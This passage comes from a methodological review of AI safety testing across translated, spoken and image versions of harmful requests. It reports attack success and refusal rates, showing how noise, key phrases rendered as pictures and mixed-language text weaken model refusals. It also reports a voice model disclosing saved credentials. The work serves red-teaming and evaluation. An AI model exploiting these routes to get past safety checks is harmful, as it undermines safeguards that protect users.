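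How many translations to review depends on the size of the gap the researcher hopes to detect. None of the prompts rated for Yoon and colleagues got the lowest mark on either scale. But with 50 prompts per language, the true failure rate in a language could still be almost 6%. Interpreting a five-point gap between languages requires a tighter bound. Reviewing 300 translations without finding a serious error would lower it to about 1%.

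Checking every item by hand is possible but laborious. In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) had at least two people check every item in a ten-language set of image-text pairs, and kept an item only if the reviewers agreed. They rejected 45,000 of 145,440 candidates and corrected 18% of those they kept. These figures include items with faulty images or unreadable lettering, so a text-only test would probably lose a smaller share of its items.

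### Removing failures from every language

Dropping a bad translation from only one language makes the sets unequal. Suppose a test has 200 requests. Fifty are so blatant that the tested model always refuses them, and it gives harmful answers to 20% of the other 150 in both English and Thai. If the translator refuses to translate the 50 blatant requests and they are dropped only from the Thai set, the attack success rate is 15% in English (30 of 200) and 20% in Thai (30 of 150). The gap disappears once the researcher removes the same 50 requests from the English set.

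With many languages, this rule can exclude a large share of the requests. If each of 11 languages independently loses 5% of them, only 57% remain in all 11. It is therefore worth repairing failed translations before excluding any requests. In the two test sets that needed repair, Al Sahili and colleagues found 978 failures among 6,820 translations, counting omissions and broken formatting as well as refusals. They had GPT-4o translate these again from the English instead of patching the faulty text, and after several rounds only four were missing. Because the repaired translations came from a different model than the rest, the dataset should record which model produced each translation.

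Format checks miss some failures. In a later screening, 1.2% of the translations that Al Sahili and colleagues audited were still in English, although they had passed every structural test. An automatic language detector finds most such cases. The researchers calculated the acceptance rate by dividing the number of accepted translations by the number they had intended to make. Dividing by the number they kept would have given 100%, however many had failed.

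A published comparison should list exclusions by type of harm and by language. If a study started with 300 requests and reports results for 240, readers need to know whether the missing 60 were a random mixture or nearly all the requests about drugs.

### Requests in two languages

Many bilingual people mix languages, and a Hindi speaker may keep English technical terms in an otherwise Hindi sentence. Translators do the same, so even a full translation can contain English product names or legal terms. Unless researchers record which terms stay in English, they can't tell whether two studies of Hindi tested similar requests.

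The amount of translated text can change the result. Minionese reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused none of the requests translated fully into Yoruba but 18% of those that mixed Yoruba and English. Zhou and colleagues' Spanish test, described earlier, showed that the choice of which part to translate also matters.

A simple way to measure how much of a request was translated is to divide the number of English words the translator replaced by the number of words in the original. If the translator replaced eight of 20 words, the translated share is 40%. The record should also state whether the replaced words belonged to the instruction, the harmful content or the surrounding context, and which script the translations use, since many people type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters. The benign twin should have the same parts translated into the same language. If the harmful request is half Spanish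 and its twin is entirely Spanish, a difference in refusals could come from the language mixture instead of the harm.

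## Making and checking spoken versions

A recording that keeps every word of a request still adds a voice, speed, volume, background sound and a particular way of reading each number and symbol aloud. How the tested system processes sound determines which of these can change its answer.

### What the system does with sound

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides speech systems into three designs. In a cascaded system, the transcribe-first design described earlier, the language model never receives the speaker's tone or emotion, and an accent can change its answer only by causing transcription errors. A multimodal system feeds the output of an audio encoder to a language model that also accepts text, with no transcript in between. An audio-native system reasons over the speech itself and relies little on text at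 any stage. Tone of voice can affect the answer in both multimodal and audio-native systems.

If a cascaded system refuses more requests when they are spoken angrily than when they are spoken calmly, the difference must come from the transcripts or chance. With the other designs, the model may be reacting to the anger. A researcher who tests a cascaded system should therefore save the transcripts and type them into the language model. If the typed transcript is treated the same way as the recording but the original text isn't, the recogniser's errors explain the gap.

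Some products process both the audio and a transcript of it. GPT-4o takes in sound directly, but OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a separate moderation model that checks a transcript of the user's speech and can block the answer. As with other filters, researchers should record blocked answers separately.

Aloufi and colleagues compared typed and spoken requests in 14 harm categories, with 100 prompts in each. A synthesiser read every prompt in the same neutral female American voice, so that differences between categories would reflect the content and not the speaker. The two models tested, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, refused 46% and 50% of the spoken requests they understood, and gave risky or harmful answers to 11% and 10%. Phi-4 refused 85% of the requests involving privacy violations but only 10% of those on controversial topics, so its overall refusal rate depends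 heavily on the mix of categories.

Aloufi and colleagues measured safety as 31% worse in speech than in text for Qwen2-Audio and 22% worse for Phi-4. These are relative changes, so a safety rate that fell 25 points, from 80% to 55%, would be 31% worse. The researchers attribute their results to system design, but they tested only these two multimodal models and no cascaded or audio-native system. The difference between the two models could just as easily come from how their developers trained them to refuse. The safety labels are also uncertain, since a researcher on the team agreed with the judge model on only 68% of labels in a small sample.

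### From source text to script

The typed and spoken versions should come from the same file. Researchers usually make the recording with a speech synthesiser, a program that reads text aloud, but some texts don't suit it. In its card, OpenAI lists equations and code as hard to convert, and expects some information to be lost where a text uses spacing or symbols for layout. OpenAI either left such items out or rewrote them before converting them. For VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues removed or rewrote prompts that were too long, ambiguous or hard to transcribe.

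Any rewriting has to go into the typed version as well, or the two formats will carry different requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) built a test for assistants in smart glasses and sensibly edited the requests before synthesising the speech. Fifteen annotators corrected the requests and made them sound natural, and each item pairs the recording with the corrected text.

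The researcher needs to decide how numbers and abbreviations will be spoken before synthesising the audio. A synthesiser may read "Dr." as "doctor" or "drive", and "3/4" as three quarters, the third of April or the fourth of March. It doesn't report which reading it used, and another program, or a later version of the same one, may produce a different reading. The researcher can avoid this by writing a script with every number, unit and abbreviation spelled out as a person would say it, and storing the script with the recording. The typed version can keep the numerals that users would type. Testing the spelled-out script as typed text too shows whether the spelling alone affects the answer.

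Technical names are another risk, because the model may not recognise a mispronounced drug or chemical name. For *S³-Bench* (2026), a set of spoken science questions, four annotators checked 400 synthetic clips against online dictionaries and videos. They judged 98% to 100% of their clips accurate, or about four errors in total. Slang names for drugs may be mispronounced more often, since they are rarer in dictionaries and probably in the synthesiser's training data.

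### Voices, loudness and background noise

A single voice suits a comparison between kinds of request, but a conclusion about speech in general needs many voices. Feng and colleagues' emotion test, described earlier, showed how much a conclusion can depend on delivery. The number of voices matters as much as the number of requests. If the attack success rate varies between voices with a standard deviation of 5 points, a test with one voice has that error no matter how many requests it includes. With ten voices, that error falls to about 1.6 points.

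The simplest design gives each request one voice, chosen at random within each harm category. This keeps one attempt per request. It also prevents one speaker from reading all the fraud requests and another from reading all the self-harm requests, which would make the effects of voice and category impossible to separate.

Evidence on whether the speaker's voice affects safety differs between models. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with its three official voices and 27 English voices from many countries, and found no difference in safety behaviour. Aloufi and colleagues had each of 700 prompts read in 48 ways, varying gender, accent and emotion. For the same requests, Phi-4's answers differed in severity between African accents and English or American ones. In Qwen2-Audio, the largest difference was between Indian accents and American or Australian ones.

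If a recording is too quiet, a model may mishear it and deflect, which can look like a safe response. Researchers should therefore bring all recordings to the same loudness and sampling rate (the number of sound measurements per second), as Aloufi and colleagues did. They should test background noise in a separate condition, because it may affect both understanding and safety. VoxSafeBench has a clean condition with neutral voices and a varied one with different accents, ages and emotions. In 30% of the varied clips, Wang and colleagues also mixed in public noise or classical music at 40% of the speech's amplitude, about 8 decibels quieter than the speaker. Because the voices and the background sound changed together, a difference between the clean and varied results can't be attributed to either one.

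### Checking recordings by transcription

To check a recording automatically, the researcher runs it through a speech recogniser and computes the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words in the original. Both texts must follow the same spelling rules. If the source text is "Pay Dr. Lee $500" and the transcript is "Pay doctor Lee five hundred dollars", a word-by-word comparison counts two wrong words and two added ones, so the word error rate is 100% even though the recording is perfect. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, put both texts in lower case, removed punctuation and spelled out digits before scoring.

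Wang and colleagues transcribed every synthetic clip with the recogniser Whisper-large-v3 and discarded those with a word error rate above 5%. This allows no errors in a request of fewer than 20 words. A request of 40 words may contain two errors, and those could be the two words that made it harmful. The filter also affected accents unevenly, discarding 6.8% of clips in Indian English and 9.2% in African English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across the varieties of Chinese. The African English clips that remain are the ones Whisper transcribes most accurately, so they may be easier to understand than the speech of real users with those accents. Because a high error rate can also result from recognition mistakes on a sound clip, it is better to listen to the clip than to delete it on the error rate alone.

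Transcription errors can also vary with the kind of harm. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) started from 100 harmless dialogues and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in eight categories and at five levels of severity. They converted the new turns to speech with a synthesiser and transcribed them with two sizes of Whisper.

| Content of the turn | Word error rate, Whisper-Large | Word error rate, Whisper-Base |
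|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.45% | 3.01% |
| Harassment | 1.51% | 4.42% |
| Hate | 1.53% | 4.06% |
| Sexual | 1.53% | 4.81% |
| Violence | 1.55% | 4.13% |
| Dangerous activities | 1.80% | 4.82% |
| Deception | 1.80% | 5.13% |
| Self-harm | 2.83% | 7.25% |
| General unsafe content | 3.05% | 7.58% |

The larger recogniser's error rate was almost twice as high on self-harm turns as on harassment turns. A fixed cut-off would probably remove more self-harm requests than other requests, and a cascaded assistant would misunderstand them more often.

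Ivry and Watanabe think the vocabulary in these categories is harder to recognise and expect the same in real speech. As evidence, they cite their finding that resynthesising the harmless turns hardly changed the error rate. But those dialogues were already synthetic, and the check left out the unsafe turns. The synthesiser also received an emotion label with each new turn, so it may have spoken the self-harm turns less clearly.

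Even a low transcription error rate can affect safety ratings. Ivry and Watanabe had Llama 3.1 8B rate the safety of the dialogues from 0 to 1, using text alone. Given the exact text, it rated unsafe dialogues at least 0.46 lower on average than harmless ones, whatever the severity. With transcripts from the larger Whisper model, the smallest drop was 0.28, although about 98% of the words in the unsafe turns were right. This is probably because a few words make a dialogue harmful, and it can look harmless without them. Before synthesis, researchers can mark the words that make each request harmful and then require all of them to appear in the transcript. They should also report error rates and discarded clips separately for each harm category.

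### Checking recordings by ear

A transcript can be perfect even when the voice sounds robotic, bored or sarcastic. After the automatic filter, three annotators reviewed 200 of the VoxSafeBench items, checking the meaning, the sound quality and whether they could hear the intended cue, such as a child's voice. Wang and colleagues then remade 23 of the items. The annotators disagreed mostly about emotion, which they identified in 91% of clips, compared with 98.5% for child voices. If the sample was representative, a similar share of the unreviewed clips are weak.

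Like reviewers of translations, listeners should write down what they hear before they see the source text. They should also note any emotion or accent they hear, even in a voice the researcher considers neutral. Two listeners outside the VoxSafeBench team identified each accent at least 90% of the time. As Wang and colleagues point out, this shows that people can tell the accents apart but not that a native speaker would find them authentic.

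Human recordings need checks too. In *RedVox*, which uses real voices in five languages, speech-detection software found 32 recordings that contained no speech, for instance because a microphone had failed.

### What synthetic speech lacks

Synthetic speech is usually cleaner than the speech people send to an assistant. *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a benchmark in more than 100 languages and dialects, notes that tests built on synthetic speech often lack real-world noise and linguistic variation. To measure what is missing, Tuncer and colleagues made synthetic versions of the sentences in 507 recordings that volunteers had made on their own devices, adding features of the original recordings one at a time. They then compared speech recognisers' errors on the synthetic versions and the originals.

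The recognisers' word error rates averaged 5.7 points lower on speech made with a stock voice from the synthesiser XTTS-v2 than on the real recordings. The whole synthetic set was only about as good a guide to the real error rate as nine randomly chosen real recordings. Choosing a stock voice with the speaker's pitch didn't help. Adding the original recording's acoustic character, including its frequency balance, background noise and file compression, made the set as good a guide as 45 real recordings.

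Imitating the speaker's voice helped in a different way, by making it more likely that the same sentences were difficult in the real and synthetic sets. With a second synthesiser, Chatterbox, the correlation between real and synthetic difficulty rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The best copies combined the speaker's voice with the sound of the original recording and were worth 122 real recordings, although the confidence interval ran from 49 to 239. A third synthesiser, VoxCPM2, produced the closest imitations, but they were too clear. Error rates on them were about 10 points too low, and the set was worth only three real recordings.

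The gap between error rates on real and synthetic speech can be especially large for children. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a recogniser trained only on real children's speech had a word error rate of 13.1% on real recordings and 4.3% on synthetic ones. A safety test that uses synthetic child voices would therefore probably understate how often an assistant misunderstands children.

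These studies measure recognition, and a model may understand real speech less well without responding to it less safely. The most direct evidence on safety comes from Wang and colleagues, who had three adults record some of the scripts and reran those parts of the test. On the three safety measures and the one privacy measure, the results with human and synthetic voices differed by at most 3.2 points, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. But the words in these scripts were harmless, and the risk came from an angry voice or a background sound, so the study did not test whether models refuse openly harmful requests equally often in human and synthetic voices. The recordings also left out child voices and accents.

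A small version of this check is practical. For *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of whether audio models give in to users who are wrong, three people recorded 100 mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini's audio model had a baseline score of 95% with the synthetic voice and averaged 95.7% with the human voices. A safety researcher could do the same with 100 harmful requests, but this would only detect fairly large differences. If a tenth of the requests got different labels in the two kinds of recording, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about six percentage points.

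Finding speakers is harder when the content is harmful. For *RedVox*, 52 researchers volunteered to record harmful requests. Some worried that people might hear their voice out of context and associate them with the content, and only half agreed to a public release. This difficulty is one reason most speech safety tests use synthetic voices.

### Typed text with neutral audio

With a spoken request, the model receives an audio file and often the kind of typed instruction discussed earlier. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) showed that the audio and the instruction can each change the result. They gave five models 350 harmful questions in three ways: typed alone, typed with an instruction to give detailed steps, and spoken with that instruction. The table shows the attack success rate over all attempts.

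| Model | Typed | Typed with instruction | Spoken with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.5% | 19.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.6% | 10.9% | 28.1% |
| SALMONN-7B | 24.0% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.9% | 62.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Comparing the first and last columns makes SALMONN-7B look 28 points less safe in speech, but the difference in instructions accounts for 26 of those points. For the two Qwen models, most of the gap remains when both formats use the same instruction.

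In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues typed the questions and attached a recording with no speech in it, either silence or random noise lasting 2 to 14 seconds. For Qwen-Audio, this changed the attack success rate by up to 32.58%, even though the typed question stayed the same. An attack counted as successful if any of five attempts got a harmful answer. Random noise markedly affected all four open models, while silence mainly affected the two Qwen models. These models are now old, and 32.58% was the largest change across many combinations of sound and length. But *RedVox* tested newer models and also found that the mere presence of audio made problematic answers more common than with text alone.

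A comparison of typed and spoken requests therefore needs a control condition in which the model receives the typed request together with neutral audio. With the instruction included, there are four conditions:

- A: the typed request alone
- B: the typed request with the instruction
- C: the typed request with the instruction and neutral audio
- D: the spoken request with the instruction

If each letter also stands for the attack success rate in that condition, then

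D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C).

The terms on the right are the effects of adding the instruction, attaching any audio, and speaking the words instead of typing them. Suppose the four rates are 10%, 12%, 18% and 20%. The spoken requests look 10 points less safe than the typed ones, but only 2 points come from speaking the words. The size of each effect also depends on the order in which the researcher adds the parts, because an instruction may have a different effect once audio is present.

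The results with silence show that no sound is certain to be neutral. *RedVox* uses silence, ambient noise and babble (the sound of many people talking at once), each lasting six seconds, the average length of its spoken clips. It is best to report the results for each sound separately. If C is 12% with silence and 18% with ambient noise, the effect of speaking the words is uncertain by six points. The control is most useful for systems that take in sound directly, because in a cascaded system silence should produce an empty transcript.

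### Typed and spoken refusals in VoxSafeBench

Wang and colleagues presented each openly harmful request as text, as clean audio and as varied audio. The refusal rates below count harmless evasions as refusals. GPT-4o-Audio has no text result because it didn't support text input in this test.

| Model | English text | English clean | English varied | Chinese text | Chinese clean | Chinese varied |
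|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning | 94.4% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0% | 97.3% | – | 97.2% | 94.7% |
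| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 91.0% |

In English, five of the seven models with a text result refused clean audio more often than text, but only the Gemini models differed by more than a point. In Chinese, Gemini-3-Flash refused text more often than clean audio. Varying the voices changed refusal rates by less than a point in English. In Chinese, all eight models refused less often with varied voices than with clean ones, by as much as 3.4 points. The test has no condition with typed text and neutral audio, so the ten-point rise for Gemini-3-Pro in English could come from the spoken words or from the presence of a recording.

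The gaps were larger for jailbreak prompts. In English, Gemini-3-Flash refused 17% of single-message jailbreaks in text and 48% in audio, while Kimi-Audio refused 78% in text and 63% in audio. Wang and colleagues suggest that models tend to give long, detailed answers to typed jailbreaks and short refusals to spoken ones. Some of these prompts may also depend on their written form, in which case the spoken version is no longer the same request.

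Gemini-3-Pro refused openly harmful requests more often when they were spoken, but it was much less cautious with spoken requests involving private data. When asked to repeat, format or save credentials such as card numbers and passwords, it disclosed them in 24% of typed cases and 78% of clean spoken ones. It recognised such data about equally well in both formats when asked directly, so a failure to notice it is unlikely to be the cause.

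### OpenAI's tests of its voice models

To test GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI converted its existing text tests to speech with Voice Engine, its own synthesiser, and scored only the text of the model's answers. GPT-4o scored 0.95 for avoiding unsafe answers to typed requests and 0.93 for spoken ones. It scored 0.81 for avoiding needless refusals of typed requests and 0.82 for spoken ones. With 500 requests in each format, differences this small would be within the margin of error.

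OpenAI stated several limits of this method. An apparent mistake by the model may be caused by the synthesiser. The synthetic requests may not represent what users send, since they lack the range of intonation, background noise and overlapping voices found in real use. Scoring only the text of the answer also misses problems in its sound, such as unexpected noises or a change of voice.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) adds tests based on real recordings from users who agreed to share them. OpenAI also generates difficult prompts from its safety policies and converts them to speech. The two sets can give opposite results. On emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the assistant for support, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 on the synthetic prompts, up from 0.72 for the previous voice model. On real recordings it scored 0.82, down from 0.88, although the drop was not statistically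 significant. OpenAI explains that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and that users sometimes persist. The sets differ in what people say as well as how it sounds, so neither the gain nor the drop can be attributed to synthetic speech.

The comparison with older models also favours the new ones, because OpenAI built the test of real recordings around cases that the previous voice models handled badly. The card describes transcribing the recordings and then generating a response, but it does not make clear whether the model received the sound or only the transcript. The results also include work that GPT-Live passes to other models, so they describe the product and not the voice model alone. The card compares GPT-Live only with earlier voice models, not with typed versions of the same requests, so it provides no estimate of the format effect.

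## Making and checking image versions

Researchers use the phrase "image condition" for three different changes to a request. They may put the whole request in an image as text, put only its key phrase in an image as text and type the rest, or replace the key phrase with a picture. These changes can give very different results for the same model, so readers need to know which one was used to interpret a reported rate.

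### Whole request, key phrase or picture

The image benchmark MM-SafetyBench shows the key phrase of each harmful request as words, as a computer-generated picture, or as both. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee et al.) added versions that put the whole instruction in the image. The table gives attack success rates for requests about illegal activity.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-38B | LLaVA-v1.6-34B |
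|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Whole request as words in an image | 1.0% | 0.0% | 10.3% |
| Key phrase as words, rest typed | 3.1% | 4.1% | 17.5% |
| Key phrase as a picture, rest typed | 77.3% | 45.4% | 78.4% |
| Key phrase as picture and words, rest typed | 11.3% | 2.1% | 17.5% |

Qwen2.5-VL looks 77 points less safe with the picture version than with typed text, but the difference is one point when the whole request is shown as words.

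The picture probably loses part of the request, as the photographed drug packet did in the earlier example. When the image also showed the key phrase in words, Qwen2.5-VL's rate dropped to 11.3%. Alternatively, the model may have recognised the illegal act and helped anyway because no words prompted a refusal. The rates don't show which explanation is right, so a picture version is a poor measure of the format effect.

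Of these changes, only showing the whole request as words in an image keeps the content fixed and moves all of it into the new format. Showing just a key phrase this way keeps the meaning if the typed text clearly refers to it, but the model then has to combine the image with the typed text. That suits a study of mixed input, but researchers shouldn't report the result as the effect of images in general.

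### Typed text that gives away the harm

A related fault in many image benchmarks is that the typed text already contains whatever makes the request harmful. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this visual safety information leakage. One of its examples pairs a picture of a fake identity document with a typed question about making fake identification. A model can refuse this pair without using the picture, so the test mainly measures how the model handles typed text.

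To measure leakage, Hu and colleagues had a judge model, Llama Guard 3 Vision, label the image-text pairs in four benchmarks, once with the image and once from the typed text alone. In SafeBench, it labelled 54.8% of the pairs unsafe with the image, and 54.4% unsafe both with the image and from the text alone. The difference between these two figures was under one percentage point in all four benchmarks. But this check is weaker than it looks, because a judge that made little use of the images would produce the same agreement.

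Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, to be safer using only text examples. Its share of safe answers on SafeBench rose from 51% to 96%, close to the 99% it reached after training on image-text pairs. On VLSBench, which Hu and colleagues built to avoid leakage, the same text-only training raised the share from 7% to just 14%. Training on image-text pairs raised it to 21%, which is still low.

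To build VLSBench, the researchers had language models write harmful questions about an image, then had GPT-4o rewrite each question until it was harmless by itself. They discarded questions that still revealed the harm or had lost their original meaning, then removed image-question pairs that didn't match or weren't harmful. VLSBench is a good test of whether a model can combine an image with text, but it doesn't measure a format effect, because the harm depends on the picture and the typed question has no harmful version to compare it with.

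A typed caption describing the picture can serve as an approximate match. Hu and colleagues tried this on 200 pairs and concluded that models are safer with captions than with images, but the results from only one of their two image models support that. With captions, the share of safe answers rose from 16% to 22.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B but fell from 17% to 11.5% for InternVL2.5-8B. A caption also states things that a picture only suggests, so the content isn't quite the same.

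Researchers can check for leakage by sending the typed part without its image, but they need to read the answers. Qwen2-VL-7B refused 1% of the VLSBench questions with the image and 19.5% without it, although the questions alone are harmless. Many of the refusals without the image were probably complaints that it was missing. When the image shows the whole request, the typed part should be a neutral instruction such as "respond to the request in the image".

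### How images change ordinary answers

A model may handle even a harmless question differently when it appears in an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.2 and six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using seven benchmarks and five input modes. Five of the benchmarks are plain text: MMLU and GPQA (knowledge), ARC (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). For the other two, QASPER and SQuAD, the researchers used images of real scientific papers and Wikipedia pages.

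The input modes were:

- text alone
- an image of the question with a typed instruction
- an image containing both the question and the instruction
- one pass: the same image, with a typed request to transcribe it and then answer, all in one response
- two passes: the model transcribes the image, then receives its own transcript as a new typed question

Except on the real documents, the images showed black text on a white background. GSM8K produced the largest differences in accuracy.

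| Model | Text | Image, typed instruction | Image alone | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 85.1% | 96.5% | 77.9% | 68.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 49.5% | 42.5% | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 95.6% | 94.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 4.9% | 8.1% | 75.9% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 20.2% | 24.8% | 20.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 4.5% | 94.9% | 66.4% | 96.1% |
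| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 39.6% | 30.7% | 56.9% | 94.8% |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when the question moved into an image, while InternVL3.5-8B lost none. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the position of the instruction mattered far more than the format of the question. Its accuracy was 95% when the instruction was inside the image and under 5% when it was typed alongside. Differences on the other plain-text benchmarks were mostly smaller. On MMLU, six of the seven models did better with text than with the image alone, five of those six by less than 8 points.

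Most models wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter for images than for typed questions. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 617 characters for typed questions and 32 for images, because it answered the images without working through the problem. Among the 5,245 errors that Sun and colleagues classified, calculation mistakes made up a larger share on images than on text (16.7% against 11.1%), while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed.

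When the researchers added "Please think step-by-step" to the image, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 31% to 87%. They also retrained the model on its own correct solutions to typed questions, paired with images of those questions. Accuracy on images reached 93% without changes to the vision encoder. So the model could evidently read and solve most of the questions. But retraining only the vision encoder raised accuracy to 85%, so poor image processing may still have contributed to the missing reasoning.

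In the same experiment, Pixtral-12B answered 73% of the image questions correctly with the added instruction. It answered only 3.8% of the typed questions correctly, but those prompts didn't include the instruction. The instruction, rather than the image, may therefore have caused the 69-point difference.

Shorter answers may contain less harmful detail, making images look safer. But a model that skips its reasoning may also skip considering whether to refuse, which would make images less safe. Sun and colleagues tested neither possibility. A safety researcher can at least report the average answer length in each format.

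Their results on real documents show a different problem. GPT-5.2 answered QASPER questions with 52% accuracy from typed text and 77% from images of the papers. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because such models have seen many PDF pages in training. But GPT-5.2 reached 71% when they rendered the text as plain images, so the look of real pages can explain only a small part of the gain. In SQuAD, some Wikipedia screenshots were worded differently from the typed passages, so the content changed along with the format. Anyone who uses screenshots needs to proofread them against the typed version.

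### The two-pass test

The two-pass test helps to separate reading errors from other effects of an image. The researcher first gives the model the image and asks only for a transcript. In a new conversation, the model then receives that transcript as typed text, under the same settings as the original typed version. If *T* is the result for the original text, *I* for the image and *P* for the transcript, then

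*I* − *T* = (*P* − *T*) + (*I* − *P*).

The first term on the right is the effect of replacing the original text with the model's transcript. The second is the effect of showing the image instead of the typed transcript. For Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K, the gap of −62.9 points splits into +1.2 and −64.1, so reading errors explain none of it. If the rates in a safety test were 10% for text, 12% for the transcript and 20% for the image, two points of the gap would be due to transcription and eight to the image.

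The split can mislead if the researcher doesn't inspect the transcripts. GPT-5.2 did as well with images as with text on GSM8K, but it scored 28 points lower on its own transcripts. It must have had a problem transcribing the questions or answering the transcripts that didn't affect its direct answers to images. InternVL3-8B scored ten points higher on its transcripts than on the original text, so the two typed prompts can't have been equivalent for that model. Average transcription accuracy is a poor guide to such problems. Across models and tasks, the correlation between word error rate and two-pass accuracy was only 0.16, perhaps because a single wrong digit can change the answer.

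Asking for a transcript and an answer in one response is less informative, because the model can still use the image when it answers. It also doesn't reliably improve answers. When van Sprang and colleagues tried it, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 9 points on one set of mathematics problems and lost 5 on another, while DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost 13 points on MMLU.

A model asked to transcribe a harmful request may refuse, or it may respond to the request instead of copying it. In a separate transcription check with harmless text, 15 of 300 outputs followed an instruction in the image. Refusals and responses each need their own label because neither shows that the model misread the words. Matched harmless requests in the same font and layout can give an estimate of reading accuracy that refusals are less likely to distort.

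### Fonts, colour and size

Findings about fonts differ between studies. Sun and colleagues compared their standard font with white-on-black text, a monospaced font (every letter has the same width) and a handwriting font. Style alone changed accuracy by up to 38 points, and 38 of 60 comparisons with the standard font were statistically significant. Handwriting caused the largest drops in accuracy and was the only style that lowered it on average. In a small check with two models, the handwriting caused few transcription errors, and these didn't predict which questions the models got wrong.

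Van Sprang and colleagues found no clear effect of font on accuracy when they showed models MMLU questions in DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font. For most models, accuracy differed by less than 2 points between fonts. The largest difference was 5.3 points, for Phi-3.5.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two models in *VISTA-Bench* and found that Arial, Times New Roman and Cambria gave similar accuracy, but Brush Script, which imitates handwriting, was consistently worse. With Brush Script, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.5% to 64.5%.

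Sun and colleagues suggest that they found a font effect because they measured accuracy, whereas van Sprang and colleagues measured whether answers were consistent. This can't fully explain the effect, because van Sprang and colleagues also used accuracy in their font comparison. Other differences between the studies are more promising explanations. Van Sprang and colleagues told the models to reason step by step and tested fonts only on MMLU, while Sun and colleagues included mathematics and programming and gave no such instruction in their main tests. The 38-point difference is also the largest of 60 results, so a typical difference would be smaller. No study has varied these factors one at a time. For now, it is reasonable to expect small differences between ordinary printed fonts, test this with a second font, and treat handwriting as a separate condition.

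Researchers agree more that type size and resolution matter. Van Sprang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94% of questions without error at 200 dots per inch but only 57% at 50, while InternVL3-14B stayed at 89%. Liu and colleagues got the lowest accuracy with 9-point type and the highest with 32- to 48-point type. At 64 points, accuracy levelled off or fell slightly as lines wrapped more often. Colour had a less obvious effect. Most of the models van Sprang and colleagues tested did better with red or yellow text than with black.

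The gap between text and images also varies between models and between studies of the same model. VISTA-Bench contains 1,500 questions, each as typed text and as a rendered image, and Liu and colleagues ran it on more than 30 models. Accuracy was lower on the rendered versions by 31 points for NEO-9B-SFT and by 1.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 lost 13 points on VISTA-Bench's knowledge questions that came without a picture, but only 1.4 points on MMLU in tests by Sun and colleagues.

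Studies can even disagree about which model has the larger gap. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues found a smaller gap for Qwen3-VL-8B than for InternVL3.5-8B, and attributed this to Qwen's better text recognition. Sun and colleagues found the reverse on MMLU, with losses of 7.4 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.2 for InternVL3.5-8B. The difference may be due to the instructions, since Liu and colleagues also found that InternVL3.5-8B was sensitive to prompt wording and did much better on MMLU when told to reason step by step. A published gap therefore reflects the rendering and prompt as well as the model.

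All three studies measure accuracy on harmless questions, so they don't show whether an image makes a model more likely to help with a harmful request.

### Safety with the whole request in an image

Lee and colleagues tested this more directly. The 11.6-point rise over typed text mentioned at the start is an average over three models and 13 categories of harm. The rise was 8.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 12.4 for InternVL3-38B and 13.9 for LLaVA-v1.6-34B.

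The increase varied widely between categories. It averaged 19.7 points in the four that cover legal, financial and health advice and government decisions, and 8.0 points in the other nine. A "harmful" answer in the advice categories may just be advice that should come from a professional, so the overall average overstates the change for more serious requests. The rate for illegal activity rose by only 2.4 points on average, and LLaVA's rate for malware fell by 13.6 points.

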